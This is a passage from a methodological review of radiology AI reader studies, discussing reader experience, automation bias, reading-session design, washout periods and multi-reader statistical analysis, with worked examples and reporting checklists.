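In the chest X-ray example from the start, the unaided reader had an AUC of about 0.81, calculated from three levels of suspicion. If the same reader had misunderstood the scale and rated every case either 0 or 100, only one point on the curve would remain, at 67% sensitivity and 82% specificity, and the AUC would be about 0.75. If the reader then learned to use the scale properly before the aided session, the paper would report a gain of 0.06 even if the software had contributed nothing.

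*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) describes its readers' training well. Before the test, radiologists worked through written instructions, a chart of the findings they would rate, the AI's measured performance and a video of the screen they would use. They then answered comprehension questions and practised on cases with real predictions from the same AI. The paper also reports that the radiologists received a bonus payment for effort, and that they came from teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely, and from a Vietnamese hospital group.

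### Do less experienced readers gain more?

Zhao and colleagues divided readers into three groups by years of experience and pooled the results. The number of studies differs between groups because few studies had readers in all three.

| Experience | Studies | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 7 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
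| 5 to 9 years | 6 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 years or more | 10 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Sensitivity rose by 15 points in the least experienced group, 14 in the middle group and 8 in the most experienced. Experienced readers had fewer missed cancers left to find, and AI removed a little over a third of the misses at every level, so the point gains are weak support for the common view that AI mainly helps juniors. Readers with under 5 years' experience went from missing 38 cancers in every 100 to missing 23, a fall of 39%. The fall was 38% for the middle group and 35% for the most experienced.

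The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the least experienced readers' unaided sensitivity runs from 0.44 to 0.77, so it reaches the estimate for the most experienced group. Zhao and colleagues warn that many studies had only one reader in a group. Such studies can't separate the effect of experience from one person's habits. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a 2025 study of lung cancer, had two readers. AI significantly improved the accuracy of the reader with 26 years' experience but not that of the reader with 15 years, who had done better unaided. Two readers are too few to show that AI helps more experienced readers more, and a two-reader study with the opposite result would be no better evidence that it helps juniors more.

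Comparisons within a larger study are more convincing. Ueda and colleagues had 18 readers look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. With AI, the sensitivity of readers with under five years' experience rose to about the level of those with ten or more. Hsu and colleagues had three readers at each end of the experience range and also found that AI helped the less experienced more.

### A study of 140 radiologists

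Yu and colleagues tested the common view on a much larger scale, and their results did not support it (*Nature Medicine*, March 2024). They analysed 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of finding on chest X-rays from 324 patients. Of these, 107 each read 60 cases once, half with AI and half without. The other 33 each read their 60 cases four times, with and without AI and with and without the patient's history, with two weeks between sessions.

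The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100. Five chest radiologists with at least ten years' experience had done the same, and their average served as the reference standard. The main measure was the reader's error, meaning how far their probability was from this average. A reader who gave 70 when the average was 95 had an error of 25. The benefit of AI was how much it reduced this error.

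The effect of AI varied between radiologists, from increasing their error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would benefit, using answers from the 136 radiologists who completed a survey. It asked about their years of experience (split at the median of six), whether they specialised in chest radiology, and whether they had used AI tools.

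Together, these characteristics did not help predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09 points, and those predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07. With perfect prediction, the two halves would have differed by 0.83 points. Each characteristic was also a poor predictor on its own, and repeating the analysis with AUC gave similarly poor predictions. The accuracy of the AI mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8.

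Yu and colleagues also found that poor unaided performance did not reliably predict a larger benefit from AI. A simple analysis suggested that it did, but that analysis was distorted by regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad score to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 20 radiologists all have a true sensitivity of 70% and the software has no effect. Each reads 50 cancers without AI and again with it, and luck in one session is unrelated to luck in the other. The half with the lower unaided scores will average about 65% by chance, and the other half about 75%. Both halves will average about 70% with AI. The study would appear to show that AI raised the sensitivity of weak readers by 5 points and lowered that of strong readers by 5.

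Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided skill on some cases and the effect of AI on others. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false association appeared between the two. Grouping readers by years of experience doesn't cause this problem, because experience is fixed before anyone reads a scan. A paper that claims a larger benefit for "low-performing" readers should therefore state how the investigators identified them.

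### Results since 2024

Later evidence is mixed. The strongest support for a larger benefit among juniors comes from fracture studies. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that AI raised sensitivity by 21 points for junior clinicians (95% confidence interval 14 to 28) and by 10 points for senior ones (−2 to 23). They state that they counted board-certified specialists as senior whatever their years of practice, and other clinicians as senior after more than five years. They report the difference between the groups as significant, but a rough comparison of the two published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.13. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, also concludes that trainees and non-specialists generally gain most.

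Breast imaging looks different. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, sensitivity with AI rose by 8.7 points for senior residents, 4.7 for junior residents and 2.0 for consultants. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior readers.

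In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction*, six radiologists used ultrasound and clinical data to judge whether a transplanted organ was working poorly. Their unaided accuracy was unrelated to seniority, and the senior radiologists gained more from AI. Six readers are too few to show that seniors generally gain more, but the result makes sense if years in radiology gave little practice at this unusual task.

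*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* tabulates results for commercial products from Japanese approval documents. For a product that detects aneurysms, a summary score similar to the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.697 for radiologists with under five years' experience and from 0.799 to 0.822 for the others. For another product, the score rose from 0.713 to 0.772 for three radiologists and from 0.714 to 0.771 for seven non-specialists, so the two groups' starting scores and gains were nearly the same. For a third, the table describes the readers only as 20 radiologists from the United States, so results can't be compared by experience or specialty.

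### How both findings can hold

Junior readers can gain more from AI on average even when experience is a poor guide to who will gain. Suppose AI raises juniors' sensitivity by 12 points on average and seniors' by 8, but individual changes in both groups range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 25. A large enough study would find the difference between the averages, but a hospital that gave the software only to juniors would exclude many seniors who would have benefited and include some juniors whom it made worse.

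The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues pooled sensitivity and specificity, while Yu and colleagues tested how experience related to error and AUC. In the Yu study, AI raised sensitivity by 1.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radiologist, while specificity fell for some and rose for others. A gain in sensitivity and a loss in specificity can largely cancel out in a measure of overall error. Yu and colleagues do not report whether experience predicted the gain in sensitivity alone, so their results don't directly contradict the pattern in the pooled studies.

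The range of readers also differed. All 140 readers in the Yu study were radiologists, and its split at six years grouped those in their first year with those in their sixth. Some of the studies reviewed by Zhao and colleagues included medical students, residents or, in one case, an anaesthetist. Experience may matter a great deal between a student and a consultant but very little between two qualified radiologists.

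How much AI helps a reader probably depends mainly on the gap between the reader's skill at the particular task and the AI's. Years of experience are a rough measure of the reader's skill. The AI in the Yu study performed about as well as board-certified radiologists, so it had little to add on average. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to measure how each radiologist responds to the software on representative cases before deciding who should use it. Papers can help by reporting each reader's results with and without the AI.

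### Nine readers and the AI's false aneurysms

Experience may also affect how readers respond when the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Each reader interpreted every scan with and without a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The readers did not know how the investigators had chosen the cases.

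Kim and colleagues define their groups of three readers by qualification as well as years of experience. The inexperienced readers were residents with at most a year in neuroradiology, the moderately experienced were board-certified radiologists, and the very experienced were board-certified neuroradiologists. The arrows in the table run from results without AI to results with it.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
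|---|---|---|---|
| Years in radiology | 0.5 to 1 | 5 to 6.5 | 8 to 18 |
| Years in neuroradiology | 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 14 |
| False marks rated "certainly not present", out of 30 | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| MRI follow-ups recommended for false marks | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Sensitivity per aneurysm | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Specificity per patient | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

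AI helped the residents most, but it misled them more than the other groups. With it, they found every aneurysm, but they confidently dismissed only 7 of the 30 false marks and recommended more than twice as many follow-up scans for those marks as they did without it. The fall in their specificity was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but the changes in their ratings and recommendations for the false marks were. AI did not significantly change how either of the other groups rated the false marks.

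From these definitions, a hospital can conclude that residents in their first year of neuroradiology may need supervision when they use this kind of software. The study is much less informative about a general radiologist with 20 years' experience but none in neuroradiology. That radiologist's qualifications would match the moderately experienced group, but all three readers in that group had spent two or three years in neuroradiology. Years in radiology, years in neuroradiology and certification all rise together across the groups, so the study can't show which of them protects against false marks. Two of the three "very experienced" readers would be in the medium group in Zhao and colleagues' scheme.

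The lack of a significant change among the neuroradiologists doesn't prove that the AI has no influence on them, because each group had only three readers. Two radiologists told the investigators that in practice they would feel bound to follow up the AI's marks for legal reasons, even when they doubted them. The laboratory result may therefore understate how much the software would influence senior staff.

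The paper's description of the training helps in interpreting the residents' results. Before the first session, the investigators showed all nine readers five cases in which the AI's marks were correct, partly to build trust in the software. In the test set, half the scans had false marks. A resident with little else to rely on may have trusted the program more after that introduction than after one that included its mistakes. This possibility would not be apparent if the paper had reported only that "readers received training".

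AI can influence readers without benefiting them. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents gave higher overall likelihood scores with AI, but this had no significant effect on the categories radiologists use to report suspicion of cancer. A paper on reader experience should report readings that changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

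### Whether the readers represent the intended users

To judge whether a study used the right readers, you need to know who would use the software and who does the task now, and these may be different groups. The study of nasal tumours in Zhao and colleagues' review shows how much this can matter.

Nakagawa, Fujima and colleagues (2022), in *Utility of the deep learning technique for the diagnosis of orbital invasion*, trained software to judge from CT whether a tumour of the nose or sinuses had broken through the lining of the eye socket. This judgement helps surgeons decide whether to remove the eye, and it is difficult even for experienced head and neck radiologists. The readers were two general radiologists, who judged 49 test cases without the software and again about two months later with its answers.

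| | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with 6 years | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Reader with 3 years | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Software alone | – | 0.92 |

About half the cases were positive, so the unaided readers did no better than chance. Their combined specificity rose from 0.48 to 0.96 with the software, but copying the software's answer every time would have achieved 0.92, so the gain mostly reflects the software's performance.

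It is also unclear how the reader with three years' experience, who was wrong more often than right alone, got every case right with AI, including the four the software got wrong. The paper mentions no training in the signs of invasion and no feedback between the sessions. If the readers learned something in the two months between sessions, that explains part of the gain. If they had practised beforehand on a few cases with known answers, their unaided scores might have been higher and the gain smaller.

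The paper gives some indication of how much a specialist would gain from the software. Two radiologists with 6 and 15 years' experience in head and neck imaging jointly set the reference standard. Two others, with 7 and 12 years' experience, later judged all 168 cases together, and their AUC against that standard was 0.907. For a yes-or-no answer, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so they were right about 91% of the time, almost as often as the software. This suggests that the software would have little room to improve readers like them, compared with the 45 points or more that it added for the general radiologists. The evidence is limited because the paper doesn't give the second pair's subspecialty, they judged the cases together, and most of those cases were not in the test set.

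Nakagawa and colleagues are open about their choice of readers and recommend the software especially for radiologists who do not specialise in this area. Their readers fit that description, although two people from one research group's setting are a very small sample of such radiologists. The study would mislead only if someone quoted the gain as applying to a hospital where head and neck radiologists read these scans.

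Comparing readers' unaided scores with what competent users normally achieve is a useful check in any reader study. If the readers do far worse, the investigators may have chosen the wrong readers or unusually hard cases, or given too little training. When a company relies on a study from abroad, the justification the FDA expects should cover the clinicians' competence as well as the patients.

The nasal tumour study is relevant to a hospital with no head and neck radiologist, but unaided general radiologists may be the wrong comparison because the hospital could also send the scan to a specialist elsewhere. A study would need specialists among its readers to inform that choice.

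## Reporting the reading sessions and the statistical analysis

Two studies with the same cases, readers and software can report different gains if they run the reading sessions or analyse the answers differently. The main checklists have no item on reading order, so authors have to decide how much to disclose about the sessions.

### Sequential and crossover reading

In a sequential study, a reader gives two answers to each case minutes apart, so tiredness and mood hardly change between them. The FDA sees this as the design's main advantage. The design suits software that clinicians switch on only after finishing their own interpretation, which the agency calls second-reader software.

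Having readers interpret images first without AI and then with it can exaggerate the benefit of AI, because a second look can help by itself. Suppose readers find 70% of cancers at first, would find 73% after looking again without AI, and find 78% after looking again with it. The study reports a gain of 8 percentage points, of which the software contributed 5. The 8-point gain is a fair result for second-reader software, because clinicians who use it will also look twice, but it is misleading for software that shows its marks from the start.

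Second, readers who know they will see the AI's output may leave doubtful findings out of their unaided answers. If they leave out 4 in every 100 cancers that they would normally report, unaided sensitivity falls from 70% to 66% and the measured gain grows from 8 points to 12. The FDA suggests choosing some cases at random for unaided reading only, and telling the reader which ones only after they have answered. Readers then have to treat every first answer as possibly final. Each reader should have a different selection, so that every case still gets an aided reading from someone.

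Papers on sequential studies should also report the rules for changing answers. If readers could add findings after seeing the AI's marks but not withdraw any, their sensitivity could not fall and their specificity could not rise, regardless of how the AI performed.

A crossover study suits software that shows its marks from the start, but readers may do better in the second session simply from practice. Suppose true unaided sensitivity is 70%, AI adds 5 points, and practice adds 3 points in the second session. If every reader works unaided first, the study will measure an 8-point gain from AI instead of 5.

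| Design | Unaided | Aided | Measured gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases unaided first, then aided | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| Crossover | 71.5% | 76.5% | 5 |
| Crossover, but readers remember some of the AI's marks | 72.5% | 76.5% | 4 |

In the crossover study, practice helps both conditions equally and cancels out. The effect of memory does not, because readers who saw the AI's marks in the first session may recall some of them when they read the same cases unaided, which makes the software look less useful. The last row includes an assumed gain of 2 points in their unaided sensitivity in the second session from this recall. A crossover study therefore needs a washout period. It also needs more readings than a sequential study for the same precision, because two separate sessions add variability.

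The studies of missed oesophageal cancers and nasal tumours both used the design in the first row, so practice may account for part of their gains.

### Washout periods in 34 studies

The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions when readers see the same cases more than once, and notes that a longer gap may be advisable. Zhao and colleagues recorded how the 34 reader studies of cancer in their review dealt with readers' memory of the cases.

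| Safeguard | Studies |
|---|---|
| Gap of at least four weeks | 20 |
| Shorter gap | 4 |
| Randomisation, so that readers did not see the same data twice | 2 |
| No washout | 4 |
| No safeguard reported | 4 |

The four shorter gaps were two weeks, "more than a week", one week and, in the chest X-ray study by Sim and colleagues, two to six hours. The review's text gives the range as one week to six months, which omits the shortest gap.

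In the four studies with no washout, readers revised their first answer after seeing the AI's output. A washout would serve no purpose in this sequential design. The four that reported no safeguard are harder to judge. They may also have been sequential, or their readers may have seen the same images again the next day, and the two designs would bias the result differently.

### What to disclose about the sessions

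A complete account gives:

- the order of unaided and aided reading, and whether it was the same for every reader;
- how the investigators randomised cases and readers, with a flow chart;
- the gap between sessions, including the shortest gap for any reader;
- any time limit, and how long readers took in each condition;
- the clinical information on display, such as age, symptoms or earlier scans;
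- what readers knew about the share of diseased cases, since enrichment can change how they behave;
- when the AI's output appeared and in what form, such as boxes, scores or coloured maps;
- the AI's threshold for marking a finding, and how the investigators chose it;
- whether readers knew that the marks came from AI, and what they knew about its accuracy.

Most of these items take only one or two sentences to report. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a paper on software that detects fractures, covers several in a short paragraph. Three readers each interpreted 116 examinations twice, with sessions three weeks apart. A computer-generated schedule assigned 58 examinations to each order, and the investigators shuffled the cases within sessions. Readers could see the patient's age and sex but not their own earlier answers. These details let someone assessing the study see that the gap was a week short of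 the FDA's minimum. All three readers also followed the same schedule, so any leftover memory would affect the same cases for each of them. Separate schedules would have spread that effect across different cases.

Reading time deserves more attention than it usually gets. Readers with no time limit may do better unaided than they would in a busy clinic, which leaves less room for the software to improve their performance. Singh and colleagues tried to pool reading times in their review of lung nodule studies. Second-reader software added 78 seconds per scan on average, but the confidence interval ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. Software that showed its marks from the start saved an average of 11 seconds, with a confidence interval extending more than eight minutes in either direction. Average unaided times ranged from 135 to 582 seconds across studies, mostly because some used scans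 with many more nodules.

The form of the output matters because clinicians respond to a mark's appearance as well as its location. The FDA's list of factors that may affect performance includes the mark's size and shape, its distance from the abnormality, and the number of marks per case. A paper that reports only that readers "had access to the AI" omits these details.

### Telling readers that the first reader was AI

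Even a label can change what readers do. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. In double reading, two radiologists interpret each mammogram. The researchers replaced the first radiologist with a commercial AI program for about half the readings, and a radiologist always made the final decision.

The investigators used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and the AI each made a first reading. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases once, with the first reader's marks displayed. For each of these four, the investigators separately randomised whether the first reader was AI or human and whether the second reader knew which it was. All marks appeared as plain boxes so that their style would not reveal whether the first reader was AI or human. Before the study,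 the second readers practised on ten cases and received a page on the AI's accuracy and common mistakes.

Second readers corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew who the first reader was and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). After adjustment for breast density and type of first reader, the odds of a correct final decision were 1.42 times as high when the second reader knew the first reader's identity (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.78).

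Final accuracy was nevertheless lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI's threshold probably explains much of the difference. Sossavi and colleagues set it to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers. At that setting, the program found 83.6% of cancers and the radiologists 84.3%, but the program's specificity was only 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists, so it raised nearly twice as many false alarms. A stricter threshold might have changed the result.

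Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high (1.45 to 3.15) when the first reader was AI rather than a human. Second readers were more willing to overrule the AI than to overrule a colleague, mostly by rejecting its false alarms. A study that hides the source of the marks from readers may therefore poorly predict results in a hospital where readers know the source, and vice versa.

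The evidence on disclosure comes from one study with four second readers, and there is some doubt about its main result. The percentages correspond to 84 and 60 out of 440, but the paper does not print these counts. The abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was AI, whereas the results section refers to knowing whether the first reader was human or AI. The design could have produced groups of 440 under either description. The abstract also gives 79.5% as the AI's specificity, but this was the specificity of the final decision after a radiologist had reviewed the AI's marks.

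The test behind the p-value of 0.029 also treated every reading as independent, although the same four radiologists made all the final decisions and each woman's mammogram appeared four times. Every reader study has this problem, and the usual solution is to estimate the variation between readers and between cases separately.

### Why readers and cases are both samples

A hospital wants to know what will happen when its own radiologists use the software on its future patients, but the study tested other radiologists on other patients. The study's readers and cases are both samples, and the result would vary with a new set of either.

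An analysis can account for variation among readers, variation among cases, or both. Hillis and Schartz (2018) show how much this choice matters in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*. Using data from an earlier MRI study, they calculated how many cases five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC.

| What the analysis treats as a sample | Where the result applies | Cases needed |
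|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | Similar readers and similar patients | 213 |
| Cases only | Similar patients, read by these five people | 126 |
| Readers only | Similar readers, interpreting these same cases | 166 |

The smaller sample sizes support only a narrower conclusion. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for a study that aims to generalise to both the reader and case populations. In their example, even 2,000 cases would not have been enough with three readers. Researchers who can recruit only two or three readers should treat them as fixed and state that the result applies to them alone. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors all too often fail to state which populations their conclusions cover.

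The fracture study states that its analysis applies only to the three participating readers. The investigators averaged the readers' results on each examination and calculated the uncertainty from the variation between examinations, so the analysis does not show how much a fourth radiologist would gain.

### The variance of the difference

The most common way to count both kinds of variation is the Obuchowski–Rockette method. It treats a reader's measured AUC as the sum of an overall average, the effect of the reading condition, the reader's general skill, the reader's personal response to the condition, and an error. For J readers who all interpret the same cases both ways, the variance of the difference between the two average AUCs is:

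(2/J) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

The square root of this is the standard error, from which software calculates the confidence interval. The terms are:

- **σ²_TR**, the test-by-reader variance, is how much the true benefit of AI differs from one reader to another. It equals half the variance of the readers' true benefits. If the middle 95% of readers had true benefits between −0.02 and 0.08, it would be about 0.00033.
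- **σ²_ε**, the error variance, is how far one reader's measured AUC in one condition would vary if the reader interpreted other sets of similar cases. As Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022) explain in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, it also includes the reader's own inconsistency on the same image.
- **Cov1** is the covariance between the errors of one reader in the two conditions. A covariance is positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction.
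- **Cov2** is the covariance between the errors of two readers in the same condition.
- **Cov3** is the covariance between the errors of two readers in different conditions.

A reader's general skill does not appear in the formula because it affects the reader's scores in both conditions and cancels out in the difference. Cov1 has a minus sign for a similar reason, since easy cases raise both scores and barely change the difference between them.

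The last part of the formula uses the difference between Cov2 and Cov3, which measures how much the choice of cases shifts all readers' scores in one condition but not the other. An unusually easy set of cases raises everyone's scores in both conditions, so it adds equally to Cov2 and Cov3 and cancels. But if the set happens to contain many lesions that the software marks well, all the aided scores rise together while the unaided scores do not, which makes Cov2 larger than Cov3.

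The formula can also be written as the variance of the readers' observed changes divided by J, plus 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3). Adding readers shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more cases can reduce. In the MRI study that Hillis and Schartz used, Cov2 − Cov3 was about 0.0001 with 114 patients, so even with unlimited readers the 95% interval would have extended about 0.028 on either side of the estimate.

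### Five readers and a mean gain of 0.04

Suppose that five readers' AUCs change by 0.08, 0.06, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.05 when they use AI. The mean change is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.034. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.015. With only five readers, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval is 0.04 ± 0.042, or −0.002 to 0.082.

This calculation is a paired t-test, which accounts only for reader variation because it uses only how much the five changes differ from one another. If the cases happened to suit the software, all five changes would be too high by a similar amount, but the differences among them would not grow. The t-test cannot detect this, so the analysis has to add 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3).

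| Variation counted | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Readers only | −0.002 to 0.082 |
| Readers and 114 cases (Cov2 − Cov3 = 0.0001) | −0.004 to 0.084 |
| Readers and 38 cases (Cov2 − Cov3 = 0.0003) | −0.018 to 0.098 |

The second row uses the value from the MRI study, and the third assumes that a test set a third as large has three times the shared error. Accounting for the 114 cases nearly doubles the variance, but the interval widens only slightly because the multiplier falls from 2.78 to about 2.14. The multiplier is smaller because the method estimates part of the variance from the cases, not just from the five readers.

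A slightly wider confidence interval can still change the conclusion. In the MRI study, five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta using two types of scan, and the average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897. The published interval for the difference, which accounts for variation among both readers and cases, is −0.00036 to 0.088, with a p-value of 0.0517. A paired t-test based on the published variance components gives an interval of about 0.003 to 0.085 and a p-value of about 0.04. An author who chose the analysis after seeing the data could report the difference as significant or not.

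How much case sampling matters in studies of AI is hard to predict. Hillis and Schartz expect Cov2 − Cov3 to be close to zero when the two conditions are very similar. Unaided and aided reading use the same images, so this difference may often be small, but a program that strongly influences readers could make it large. Authors could answer this by publishing their variance components, but Hillis and Schartz found that researchers rarely do.

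Printing only the mean hides much more. Three very different studies could all report a gain of 0.04:

| Changes in the five readers' AUCs | Interval from reader variation alone |
|---|---|
| 0.08, 0.06, 0.01, 0.00, 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.082 |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.031 to 0.049 |
| 0.20, 0.03, 0.00, −0.01, −0.02 | −0.073 to 0.153 |

In the second study, every reader improved by about the same amount. In the third, one reader improved a lot with the software, perhaps because that reader had been struggling, and two did worse. A hospital would draw quite different conclusions from these results, but it could not distinguish them if the papers reported only the mean.

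An interval also shows whether a statistically non-significant result is informative. The interval of −0.002 to 0.082 includes zero, but also a benefit that many radiologists would consider worthwhile, so it would be wrong to conclude from that study that AI does not help. That conclusion would be reasonable if the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.01.

### What to report about the analysis

Authors can put most of the following in one table and a short paragraph:

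- each reader's AUC, sensitivity and specificity, unaided and aided;
- the mean paired difference with its 95% interval, and whether the analysis treats readers, cases or both as samples;
- the variance components, including the three covariances;
- the threshold at which a reading counted as positive;
- the analysis method, and the name and version of the software;
- the primary endpoint, and when the investigators fixed it;
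- the number of planned readings, the number completed, and what the analysis did with the rest.

Papers should report the threshold for a positive result for readers as well as for the AI. "Positive" might mean that the reader would recall the patient, or that the reader's suspicion was above 50 out of 100, and these definitions can give different sensitivities for the same reader. Papers should also state whether the unit of analysis is a lesion, a breast or a patient. A reader who finds one of a patient's two cancers has a sensitivity of 50% per lesion and 100% per patient.

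The name of the software matters because the covariances can be estimated in several accepted ways. One recalculates the AUC many times, leaving out a different case each time, and another draws repeated random samples of the cases. Free programs exist, including MRMCaov for the statistical language R, so a lack of tools doesn't justify omitting the interval. The FDA also recommends that companies validate the software they use and plot the actual ROC curves.

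The endpoint is the result investigators use to judge whether the study succeeded. The FDA advises companies to fix it in the protocol, along with the hypothesis, the success criteria, the rule for scoring readers' marks and a fallback method in case the statistical assumptions fail. If software has no effect and a study tests ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is about 40%. A paper that reported only that outcome would look convincing. If a study aims to show that aided reading is no worse than unaided reading, authors should also state the largest loss in performance they would accept and when they set that limit.

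Missing readings can change a result more than the choice of statistical method. Suppose a reader finds 70 of 100 cancers unaided, but in the aided session reads only 90 of those cases and finds 72. Leaving out the ten unread cases gives an aided sensitivity of 80%, a gain of 10 points. Counting them as misses gives 72%, a gain of 2 points. If the cases were unread because the images were difficult, the 80% figure is too high.

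*QICOM* (2026), a paper on open-source software for assessing image quality, recommends defining in advance how the analysis will handle cases that the reader skipped or judged impossible to assess, and cases with no response at all. A list of which reader should read which case provides the denominator, which is the number of expected readings. The paper's plan for a small pilot study also includes four hidden repeats among 24 cases to measure each reader's consistency. The fracture study reports its completeness clearly, with 696 interpretations from 348 reader-case pairs and no exclusions.

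### Lung nodule studies without paired data

Omitting these details also makes studies harder to combine later. Singh and colleagues' October 2026 review covered seven reader studies with 805 patients. In every study, the same readers interpreted the same scans with and without AI. None reported the paired results for individual readers and cases, or the correlation between each reader's two sets of answers.

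The reviewers could pool sensitivity from only three studies, in which AI raised it by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 18). They warn that this interval is probably too narrow because their calculation counted every combination of nodule and reader as a separate observation, which gave 2,672 observations in each condition. If six readers look at 100 nodules, the 600 observations come from only 100 nodules, and a nodule that is hard for one reader will often be hard for the others.

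Ignoring the pairing usually makes a confidence interval too wide instead, as it may have done in Zhao and colleagues' review. Singh and colleagues expect the narrowing to outweigh this widening in their own data, which would leave their interval too narrow. They may well be right, but nobody can check without the paired results. The correct interval could include much smaller gains, although the direction of the effect is fairly consistent across the studies.

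Singh and colleagues could not pool false alarms because four of the five studies that reported the number per scan gave no standard deviation. They considered borrowing one from the fifth study but decided against it because the readers, software and patients differed too much. False alarms rose with AI in four of the five studies, by between 0.05 and 1.86 per scan, which is between one extra in every 20 scans and nearly two extra in every scan. The review therefore gives an average for the benefit of the software but not for the increase in false alarms, its main drawback.

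The missing data would have been easy to supply. Six readers, 150 scans and two conditions make 1,800 rows in a spreadsheet, which authors could publish as a supplement without identifying any patient. Later researchers could then use the data to calculate the interval correctly and regroup the readers as they wished.

### A proposed minimum record

Another paper from October 2026, Olayinka's *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, proposes a short list of what every reader study should record. Olayinka analysed data from five readers who had marked cell nuclei on slides from five patients with breast cancer, once without software suggestions and later with them. Olayinka measured how often their answers matched those of a separate AI program, whose decisions stayed the same throughout.

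Readers agreed with the program on 54.66% of nuclei without suggestions and 54.73% with them. But in 1,018 of 5,188 pairs of readings (19.6%), the reader agreed with the program in only one of the two. In 515 of these pairs the reader agreed only when working with suggestions, and in 503 only when working without them, so the changes almost cancelled out. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the readers had barely changed their answers.

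The proposed minimum record asks authors to:

1. identify the readers and describe how they made their annotations;
2. distinguish missing readings from negative ones;
3. state whether the conclusions apply to the study's readers or to future readers;
4. report switches in each direction as well as the average;
5. separate sampling uncertainty from doubts about the reference standard;
6. describe the cases, slides or patients to which the estimate applies;
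7. avoid treating agreement as accuracy unless there is an independent reference standard.

The second item mattered in Olayinka's own data, where readers left 9.0% of the records blank with suggestions and 1.6% without them. Counting blanks as negative answers would have made the readers appear to find fewer nuclei with the software's help, when they had not looked at some regions.

The fourth item is the most useful addition to the usual advice. In the mammography study, for example, across 1,760 final readings of individual breasts, second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors but turned 68 correct first readings into wrong ones. Reporting only the net improvement of 145 would omit those 68 new errors.

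The proposal is one person's recommendation, based on five readers and five patients, and no expert panel has voted on it. The readers always worked without suggestions first, so the effect of practice cannot be separated from the effect of the software, and Olayinka does not claim that the suggestions caused the switches. However, the argument for recording switches does not depend on their cause. The list also omits reading order, washout, the AI's threshold and the analysis software. Authors who use it will need to add the session details and variance components themselves.

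## How missing details distort claims of clinical value

Hospitals buy software to help patients, but a reader study measures how well a few clinicians answered questions about stored images. Higher reader scores show that patients benefit only if four further claims are true, and a missing detail can undermine each of them.

1. The software caused the gain. If a paper omits the order of the readings, practice may have caused part of it.
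2. Other clinicians would gain as much with ordinary patients. Nobody can judge this without knowing how the investigators chose the cases and the readers.
3. Clinicians would make better decisions at work. That depends on how common the disease is there and how suspicious a clinician must be before acting, so the paper needs to give the share of diseased cases and the threshold.
4. Better decisions would improve patients' health. That depends on which extra cancers the readers found, so the paper needs to give their size and stage.

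| Missing detail | False conclusion it permits | Question to ask the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the readings and the gap between them | The whole gain came from the software | Did every reader work unaided first, and how long was the shortest gap? |
| How the investigators chose the cases | Any hospital will see the same gain | What were the results for easy and hard cases separately? |
| Share of cases with disease | A positive aided reading is usually right | How often would it be right at our rate of disease? |
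| Treatment of doubtful cases in the reference standard | Readers became more accurate | Does the gain remain if you count the doubtful cases the other way? |
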